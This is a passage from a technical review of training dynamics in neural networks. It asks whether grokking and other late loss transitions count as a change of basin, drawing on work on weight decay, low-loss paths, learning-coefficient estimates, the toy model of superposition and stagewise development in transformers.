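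3. The run approaches points where no small move along the set would shorten the weight vector, at least to first order. Such a point may be only a local minimum of the norm (the length of the weight vector).

For linear regression, the first stage ends at the solution closest to the starting weights, and the second ends at the solution with the smallest norm. In the addition model, these solutions are (0, 2) and (1, 1).

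Musat reached a very similar result. Weak weight decay can raise the training loss only slightly, so the network stays near the zero-loss set. There, the gradient of the training loss becomes perpendicular to the set, so only weight decay moves the network along it. When Musat trained a three-weight model on 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 from four starting points, each run first reached the plane of zero loss and then moved straight toward (1, 1, 1).

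Boursier and colleagues assume that the set of minima is a smooth surface with the Morse–Bott property, which excludes singular points. Musat's regularity theorem implies that such points are rare for smooth networks trained with squared error. Boursier and colleagues also assume that the weights stay bounded when the network is trained without weight decay. This excludes classifiers trained with cross-entropy that separate their training examples perfectly, because their weights grow without limit.

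The theorem is about optimization and does not imply that the test loss improves. If the true rule in the two-weight example were to double x₂, the model would be correct at (0, 2), and the same drift would raise its test loss from 0 to 2. On the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, weight decay shrinks the weights without changing the function. Norm reduction produces grokking only if the solutions with small weights are also the ones that generalize.

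Boursier and colleagues hid half the entries of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 and trained the product of two smaller matrices to match the visible half. The training loss quickly fell to zero, but the hidden entries remained badly wrong. Much later, all but three of the product's singular values (the strengths of its independent components) decayed towards zero, and the product matched the hidden entries too. This happened because small weights favour low rank in this setup, and the true matrix had low rank. A ReLU network with 100 hidden units, trained on ten points, showed the same sequence, although their theorem does not cover ReLU.

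### Modular addition at zero training loss

Musat also simulated grokking on addition modulo 37, using a two-layer network with 512 hidden units and about 492 training examples. The first layer's weights followed an equation derived from the norm-reduction theory. After each update, the simulation set the second layer to the smallest weights that fit every training example exactly, so the training loss was zero throughout. In five runs, test accuracy was no better than chance for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000.

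This is strong evidence that memorizing and generalizing networks can share a basin under path connectivity. Between any two updates, we can move the first layer gradually and refit the second as we go, which gives a continuous path of zero training loss as long as the hidden units' outputs on the training examples stay linearly independent. The simulated updates only approximate ordinary training, but this does not weaken the conclusion about paths, because two networks are connected if such a path exists, regardless of how it was found.

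The approximation matters more for the claim that real runs take such a path. To test this, Musat trained small networks normally with weight decay and compared each update with the direction that reduces the norm fastest at zero loss. The two matched most closely while the networks were generalizing.

### A transition without weight decay

Norm reduction can't explain every case of grokking, because some runs grok without weight decay. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* describes one such run, in which a small transformer was trained with cross-entropy on addition modulo 97, using half of the 9,409 possible pairs. The model classified every training example correctly by about epoch 1,000. The training loss then kept falling, from about 0.002 to about 0.0002, as accuracy on the unseen pairs approached 99%.

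The training run is nearly a low-loss path from the memorizing network to the grokked one, apart from brief spikes in the recorded training loss and possible rises between updates. If the level c is set below the memorizing network's loss, for example at 0.001, that network lies outside every basin, so the transition is still not a change of basin.

The same paper reports low-loss paths between independently trained networks, but these paths join two generalizing networks, so they don't show that a memorizing network is connected to a grokked one. In ten repetitions, the loss along the path stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy stayed above 99.85%. The path search and the scores used all 9,409 pairs, so every network on the path, including the two at the ends, adds almost perfectly. The networks at the ends may have learned from the whole addition table instead of grokking from half of it.

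The spikes in the loss might be jumps into a new basin, but even if they are, they are not enough to produce grokking, because similar spikes appear in runs that never grok. The researchers changed the split so that a + b and b + a were always in the same half, either training or unseen. The training set stayed the same size but covered only half of the unordered sums instead of about three-quarters. In ten runs with different seeds and splits, similar spikes still occurred, but accuracy on the unseen half stayed low.

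The researchers' explanation does not require a change of basin in the training loss. They picture one connected region of low training loss that only partly overlaps the region of low loss on unseen examples. The network enters the first region quickly and reaches the overlap later. Cross-entropy can keep the weights moving in the meantime, because its gradient stays nonzero even after the network gets every training answer right.

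This fits other results on classifiers. Boursier and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that classifiers can grok without weight decay, though usually later and less sharply, and that they know of no such case in regression. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, found grokking even in logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. It occurs when the training data are close to the boundary of being linearly separable from the origin. Nearly flat directions then keep the run near a poor solution for a long time. The loss in logistic regression is convex, so there is no barrier on the straight line between any two checkpoints.

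### Does the learning coefficient fall?

Cullen and colleagues give the main evidence for the opposite view, that grokking is a move to a basin with a lower λ. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units to add modulo 53, using 100 random seeds, and estimated λ from the training data throughout. The average estimate rose to a peak and then fell as the networks generalized, while training accuracy hardly changed.

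Their formulas also give the reversed order at other settings. The memorizing value is at most pK/2 and the generic generalizing value is K(3p − 1)/2, so for any p and K, the claimed order holds only if the trained network uses fewer than about K/3 distinct hidden units.

Cullen and colleagues instead treat the final network as a generic one of full width, because the final estimate of λ grew in proportion to K. That growth does not show that the network has full width, because λ would also be proportional to K in a network that always used a fixed fraction of its units. Such a network's λ would be below the memorizing limit if it used a quarter of its units and above the limit if it used half.

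The size of the estimates is too unreliable to distinguish these cases. Cullen and colleagues report in an appendix that estimates for a single trained model varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler's settings, so they keep the settings fixed and compare only relative values. Their appendices also do not resolve the mismatch between the parameter spaces of the two formulas.

Another problem is that the generic formula assumes 161,792 independent ways to change the network's function, but the complete addition table has only 148,877 outputs (53 for each of 2,809 pairs). Some of these changes must therefore leave the loss unaffected to second order. The baseline training set, with 40% of the pairs, has only 59,519 outputs, so λ is about 29,700 for any exact fit with a full-rank Jacobian.

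The sampler's finite resolution is a plausible explanation for the estimate's rise and fall. Cullen and colleagues used τ = 30 and γ = 5, so by the formula of Ji and colleagues, directions with curvature well below 5/30, or about 0.17, contribute little to the estimate. The estimate can fall as the curvature of more directions drops below this scale.

The late part of the runs is consistent with this. The estimate and the trace of the Hessian both peaked before the networks generalized, and both then fell. After accuracy had levelled off, the estimate continued to fall but the trace began to rise. Two directions are enough to reproduce this pattern:

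| Curvatures | Trace | Estimated λ | Exact λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 10 and 0.01 | 10.01 | 0.52 | 1 |

The steeper direction dominates the trace, and the flatter one contributes almost nothing to the estimate. The results from 100 seeds are therefore good evidence that the valley around the network changes shape during grokking, but they do not establish that the network moves to a different type of singularity.

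Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether singular learning theory could predict how long grokking is delayed. Of 500 networks trained to add modulo 53, 168 grokked. Lakkapragada estimated λ before and after the transition in these runs and compared the change in free energy with the time each network took to grok. A fitted line explained little of the variation.

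Even a close fit would have been hard to interpret, because in the chemical rate law that inspired the test, the waiting time depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference between the states. Lakkapragada leaves estimating free-energy barriers to future work.

### The missing straight-line measurement

The straight-line barrier is zero in the addition model because the valley is straight, but the valley in a larger network may be curved. Musat illustrates a curved valley with the loss (w₂ − w₁²)², which is 0 along the parabola w₂ = w₁². Weight decay would carry a network along this parabola from (2, 4) towards (0, 0), but the loss rises to 1 at (1, 2), halfway along the straight line between those points.

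Whether we report a change of basin then depends on which checkpoints we compare. If the values of w₁ at two points on the parabola differ by Δ, the barrier between them is Δ⁴/16. If w₁ moves in four steps of 0.5, the barrier between neighbouring checkpoints is only about 0.004, while the barrier between the first and last is 1. A test across a grokking transition should therefore include intermediate checkpoints.

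No published study appears to have measured the barrier between a memorizing checkpoint and a grokked checkpoint from the same run. For the closest measurements, in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) copied networks at many points on the plateau before generalization, briefly raised or lowered weight decay in each copy, and then restored weight decay to its normal value. Their 70 original runs covered three tasks: deciding whether two numbers are both odd or both even, computing the parity of a few relevant bits, and modular addition.

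Lin and Wang compared each copy with the original run, taking each network at the moment it first reached 95% test accuracy. They measured the test loss at 51 points on the straight line between the two networks. Changes to weight decay early on the plateau could leave a high barrier, but later changes left almost none, even though test accuracy was still at chance at that point. On modular addition, the barrier was low well before the effects on timing became regular.

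The sibling experiment, applied to grokking, suggests that the linearly connected region a network ends up in can be determined before the network visibly generalizes. But both networks in each comparison had already generalized, so these measurements do not give the barrier across the transition from memorization to generalization. A memorizing network could be headed for a particular region without yet being linearly connected to it.

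The result also depends on whether the barrier is measured in training loss or test loss. Lin and Wang repeated the experiment on another task, with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights instead of weight decay. The barrier in training loss again fell for late interventions, but the barrier in test loss was close to zero for most of the plateau. A future test across the transition should report both barriers.

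The timing of generalization is also evidence about confinement by noise. Late on the plateau, increasing weight decay made the network generalize earlier and reducing it delayed generalization, roughly in proportion to the change. A steady drift along a valley would produce this pattern. However, each copy started with the same random-number state as the original, so the experiment does not show how much the timing varies by chance. Ersoy and Wiesner instead attribute grokking to noise-driven escape. Escape may occur in some networks, but grokking does not require noise, since the addition model groks without any.

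Lin and Wang interpret their results as motion along a slow valley of the kind Boursier and colleagues describe. But on the task with two numbers, the norm of all the weights stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau, and its small changes did not coincide with the change in response to weight decay. Norm reduction could still contribute if a small fall in the total norm accompanies a large change in the weights that matter for the task, but a falling norm alone does not identify when the network becomes committed.

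### A verdict for each definition

For networks larger than the two-weight model, the evidence supports these answers:

| Definition of a basin | Does grokking change the basin? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow on the training loss | Yes, continually, if weight decay drives the drift | Each minimum along the valley has its own basin |
| Gradient flow on the total loss | No | Every point on one trajectory flows to the same end |
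| Low-loss straight line | Unknown | Nobody appears to have measured the barrier across the transition |
| Straight line after reordering | Unknown | A low raw barrier would settle it, but a high one would not |
| Low-loss path | No, at any level the training loss never exceeds | The run is itself a path, and Musat's simulation gives one at zero loss |
| Confinement by noise | Not necessarily | Slow drift can produce the delay without an escape |
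| Type of singularity | Not established | Estimates of λ change, but the exact value may not |
| Same computation | Yes, if the definition includes unseen inputs | The network gives different answers to them |

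## Transitions in which the training loss falls

A network that groks has already fitted its training data, so its training loss is low before and after the change. In many other late transitions, the training loss stays level for a long time and then drops. Before the drop, the network has not fitted the data and may not be in a basin of minima. Such drops can also occur when every batch contains new examples. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) points out that there is then no fixed training set to memorize.

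### Waiting near a saddle

The hyperbola loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² has a plateau of this kind around its saddle at the origin. If both weights start at 0.001, gradient flow keeps the loss above 0.99 until about time 2.1 and brings it below 0.01 by time 4.0. If they start a thousand times closer to the origin, the plateau lasts until time 5.6, but the drop still takes about 1.9. Training is slow at first because the slope near the saddle is tiny, but a downhill direction exists from the start, so the network does not have to cross a barrier.

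A second pair of weights can add a second plateau:

L = (w₁w₂ − 1)² + (w₃w₄ − 0.2)²

If all four weights start at 0.001, the loss falls from 1.04 to 0.04 at around time 3.5, stays there until around time 15, and then falls to zero. On the second plateau, the weights are near another saddle, with the first pair at its target and the second pair still close to zero. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) describes it in larger networks that start from very small weights. At each saddle, the network fits the data as well as its current level of sparsity allows, and then escapes in a less sparse direction.

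According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have proved the pattern for linear networks and for some networks with one hidden layer, but not for all of training in deeper ones. For transformers, the existing results require simplified attention layers and initial weights close to zero. A plateau in a realistic network's loss therefore does not by itself show that the network is near a saddle.

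A sharp drop in the loss can also come from gradual changes inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites experiments in which many attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text) developed gradually, but their combined effect looked abrupt.

### Six features in two dimensions

The best-studied example is the toy model of superposition, a small network that compresses six input numbers, called features, into two and then reconstructs them. In their 2023 paper on this model, Chen and colleagues give each feature i an arrow Wᵢ in the plane and a bias bᵢ. Only one feature is active at a time, with a value x between 0 and 1. If feature j is active, output i is

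ReLU((Wᵢ · Wⱼ)x + bᵢ)

Two dimensions cannot hold six perpendicular arrows, so the features interfere with each other. In the lowest-loss solution listed below, the arrows form a regular hexagon, or 6-gon. Each arrow has length 1.32, and each bias is −0.618. When a feature has value 1, its own output is 1.13, its two neighbours output 0.25, and the other three output 0. The negative biases keep the neighbours' outputs at 0 when the feature's value is below about 0.71.

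The 5-gon spaces five arrows evenly and ignores the sixth feature, for which it always outputs 0. That feature accounts for about four-fifths of the 5-gon's loss. The 5⁺-gon has the same five arrows but outputs a constant 1/12 for the ignored feature, which lowers the loss slightly.

| Solution | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

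Here the local learning coefficient, λ, is half the number of curved directions. The model has 18 parameters, and rotating all the arrows together leaves its outputs unchanged, so the 6-gon has 17 curved directions and λ = 17/2. At the 5-gon, the ignored feature's bias and the two coordinates of its arrow can also vary without effect, as long as the bias is negative and the arrow is short enough. This leaves 14 curved directions, so λ = 14/2.

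The loss falls while λ rises from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. By contrast, Cullen and colleagues found that estimates of λ fell during grokking, while the networks generalized.

### The sample size at which the posterior switches

The Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over parameters given n examples, favours the region with the lower free energy, roughly nL + λ log n, so it should switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon as n grows. In the likelihood of Chen and colleagues, the squared error has a factor of ½, so the two regions are level when

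½ · n · 0.02055 = 1.5 · log n

This gives n ≈ 1,010. Chen and colleagues add a constant of 2.75 to the right-hand side, because their prior favours small weights and the 6-gon's weights are larger. The prediction depends heavily on both choices:

| | Without the constant | With the constant |
|---|---|---|
| With the factor of ½ | 1,010 | 1,320 |
| Without the factor of ½ | 445 | 601 |

When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples. They predicted 601, but their calculation omits the factor of ½ in the likelihood they describe for the sampling. With that factor, their formula predicts a switch at about twice the observed sample size.

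The constant covers only the prior and omits the effects of curvature and of the size of the 5-gon's flat region. A total constant of about −3 would restore the agreement. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the posterior switches from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, but weaker evidence that the formula can predict where the switch happens.

### Why more data is not more training

A switch in the posterior occurs as the sample size changes, not during training. Each sample size has its own posterior, and Chen and colleagues sampled from each one separately. A training run keeps the dataset fixed, at 1,000 examples in their experiments, and moves a single network through parameter space.

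The posterior also assigns probability to a region whether or not training can reach it. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes that noise-free training can get stuck in a local minimum, whereas the posterior cannot. Its theory agreed with training after the researchers excluded the runs that got stuck. In practice, samplers can get stuck too. With 4,000 examples, most of the samplers that Chen and colleagues ran rarely left the phase they started in.

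The SGD runs started near a 4-gon, and some moved on to the 5-gon and then the 5⁺-gon. No run was observed moving from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although the posterior favours the 6-gon at 1,000 examples. The flat directions may explain this. When the ignored feature has a short arrow and a clearly negative bias, the gradient for its three parameters is zero on every training example, so neither the slope of the loss nor the noise of SGD moves them.

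Neubauer and Assis, in *toy models of superposition 2*, found the same kind of trapping in a version of the model with inputs of 0 or 1. Features that started with a short arrow and a large negative bias generally stayed inactive. When the data were sparse, hexagons had the lowest loss, but runs that started from random 4-gons did not often reach them. A few further runs with a larger step size reached them more often.

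### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues' Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that if training moves a network from one phase to another, the posterior also switches between those phases at some sample size. They do not claim that every switch in the posterior also occurs in training, so the lack of a move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon during training does not contradict the hypothesis.

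If we ignore constants and the loss falls by ΔL while λ changes by Δλ, the switch has to satisfy

n / log n = Δλ/ΔL

A solution exists only if λ rises. In all eight kinds of transition that Chen and colleagues saw during training, the loss fell and the estimated λ rose. When they included the prior's constant, they found that six of the eight probably had a matching switch, while the other two were unclear.

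This support is modest because most of these switches were calculated rather than observed. No training run made the clearest switch in the sampling, from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. Networks did move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon while training on 1,000 examples, but by the formula that gives 601, the posterior puts more weight on the 5⁺-gon only above about 1,600. The hypothesis therefore can't be used to predict when a network will change during training.

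*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) states that there is little reason in advance to expect SGD to favor the same parameters as the posterior, but reports growing evidence that it does. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning and tested it on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in a grid. The mouse's regret, its shortfall from the best possible reward, fell in sharp steps, and the estimated λ rose at each one.

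After the last step, the estimated λ gradually declined in every run, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. A change in the estimate therefore does not always mean new behaviour. Elliott and colleagues also say that nobody has yet worked out the precise relationship between the posterior and SGD.

### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used λ to look for stages without deciding in advance what the network should learn. They trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and a smaller transformer that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They estimated λ at many checkpoints, smoothed the resulting curve, and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off. They then searched for changes in each stage:

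| Model | Training steps | Main change found |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the current token alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common short sequences and begins to use position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Some heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Other heads find earlier uses of the current token, and the model learns from context |
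| Language | after 17,000 | None |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 and 126,000–320,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, while many normalization weights shrink to zero |
| Regression | after 320,000 | None |

Eight of the ten stages coincided with a recognizable change. Each model's stages were similar across five random seeds, although the language model's last stage split further in three of them. Two common measures of curvature, the Hessian's trace and its largest eigenvalue, revealed only one of the regression model's four boundaries between stages.

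The match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Hoogland and colleagues looked for the changes after drawing the boundaries. The boundaries also depend on how much they smoothed the curve and how flat they required it to be. Some changes did not line up with the boundaries. For example, the heads that later worked together in the language model began to connect in the second stage, before any measurable change in their attention patterns or in the model's outputs.

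Most checkpoints were probably not minima, so they have no exact λ. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates by pulling the sampler strongly towards each checkpoint, but they consider the reason this works an open problem. Their results are good evidence that the local shape of the loss changes along with the network's abilities, but do not establish that one change causes the other.

The estimated λ fell in the language model's third stage and in the regression model's third and fourth stages, while the regression model was still improving on typical inputs. If a later phase has both lower loss and lower λ, the simple formula gives it the lower free energy at every sample size, so the posterior never switches from the earlier phase to the later one. If these stages are transitions between phases, they are a problem for the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Hoogland and colleagues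 say that existing theories do not account for them.

### Two tests from December 2025

Lakkapragada also applied the free-energy test, which had explained little of the delay in grokking, to 60 toy models of superposition. The transition times formed three clusters, and the slope of the line relating these times to the change in free energy switched sign under a different method of detecting transitions. Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

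Ersoy and colleagues studied transitions that occur as weight decay becomes stronger. A network with three single weights shows how this can cause a jump:

(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² + κ(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)

As κ grows from 0, the best weights shrink gradually until each is about 0.79. At κ ≈ 0.397, this solution and the origin have the same total loss. Beyond that the origin is better, so the training loss of the best solution jumps from 0.25 to 1. With only two weights, the best solution instead shrinks continuously and reaches the origin at κ = 1.

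Ersoy and colleagues found five prominent jumps in a classifier with two hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits. At each jump, the network lost the ability to recognize one or more digits. Three separately trained networks gave indistinguishable curves, with jumps at the same distances from the origin. Near the fourth jump, the curvature of the training loss became negative in at least one direction, as Ersoy and colleagues expected for a network approaching the boundary between two regions.

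In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, the network may be near a saddle during a loss plateau. Ersoy and colleagues instead trained the network to convergence at each strength of weight decay, so it moved from one minimum to another with a saddle between them. Like sample size, the strength of weight decay is a setting that the researchers changed, and they leave open how these jumps relate to the path of an ordinary training run.

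### Which of these moves change the basin?

If basins are defined by path connectivity, a training run whose loss never rises above its plateau stays in one basin at that loss level, because the run is itself a path that stays at or below that level. The move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon therefore stays in one basin if the loss does not rise on the way. This argument does not apply to the move to the 6-gon, because no run made that move.

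The 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon can differ in the sixth bias alone. Along the straight line between them, that bias increases from −1/12 to 1/12, and the loss stays at 0.06874 until the bias reaches 0, then falls to 0.06180. The loss never rises, but the barrier formula still gives 0.0035 because it compares the loss with the weighted average of the end losses, which has already fallen by the halfway point. For checkpoints on either side of a drop, researchers should therefore also report how far the loss rises above the higher of the two end losses.

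We can rotate the 6-gon so that its sixth arrow points into the middle of a gap between two of the 5-gon's arrows. If the 5-gon's sixth arrow has length zero and its sixth bias is just below 0, the loss halfway along the straight line between the two is about 0.078. This is higher than the loss at either end and gives a barrier of at least 0.02, although another rotation or a curved path might give a lower one.

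If a basin is a region around a type of singularity, both moves lead to a new phase, since λ rises from 7 to 8.5. But λ alone would not distinguish the 5⁺-gon from the 6-gon, which has a lower loss and stores one more feature.

Under the textbook definition, whether a network changes basin when its loss falls depends on the kind of plateau it was on. Gradient flow from a point near a saddle continues to the later minimum, so the network was in that minimum's basin all along. At a 5-gon with an inactive sixth feature, gradient flow stops, so a network that later leaves has changed basin. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by continuing training from the plateau with small steps on the full dataset. If the loss eventually drops, the network was not at a minimum. If the loss stays level, either the network was at a minimum or the run was too short.

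For the transformers, we would have to measure the loss along the lines between checkpoints from before and after each stage. For the stages that lasted tens of thousands of steps, we would also need intermediate checkpoints.
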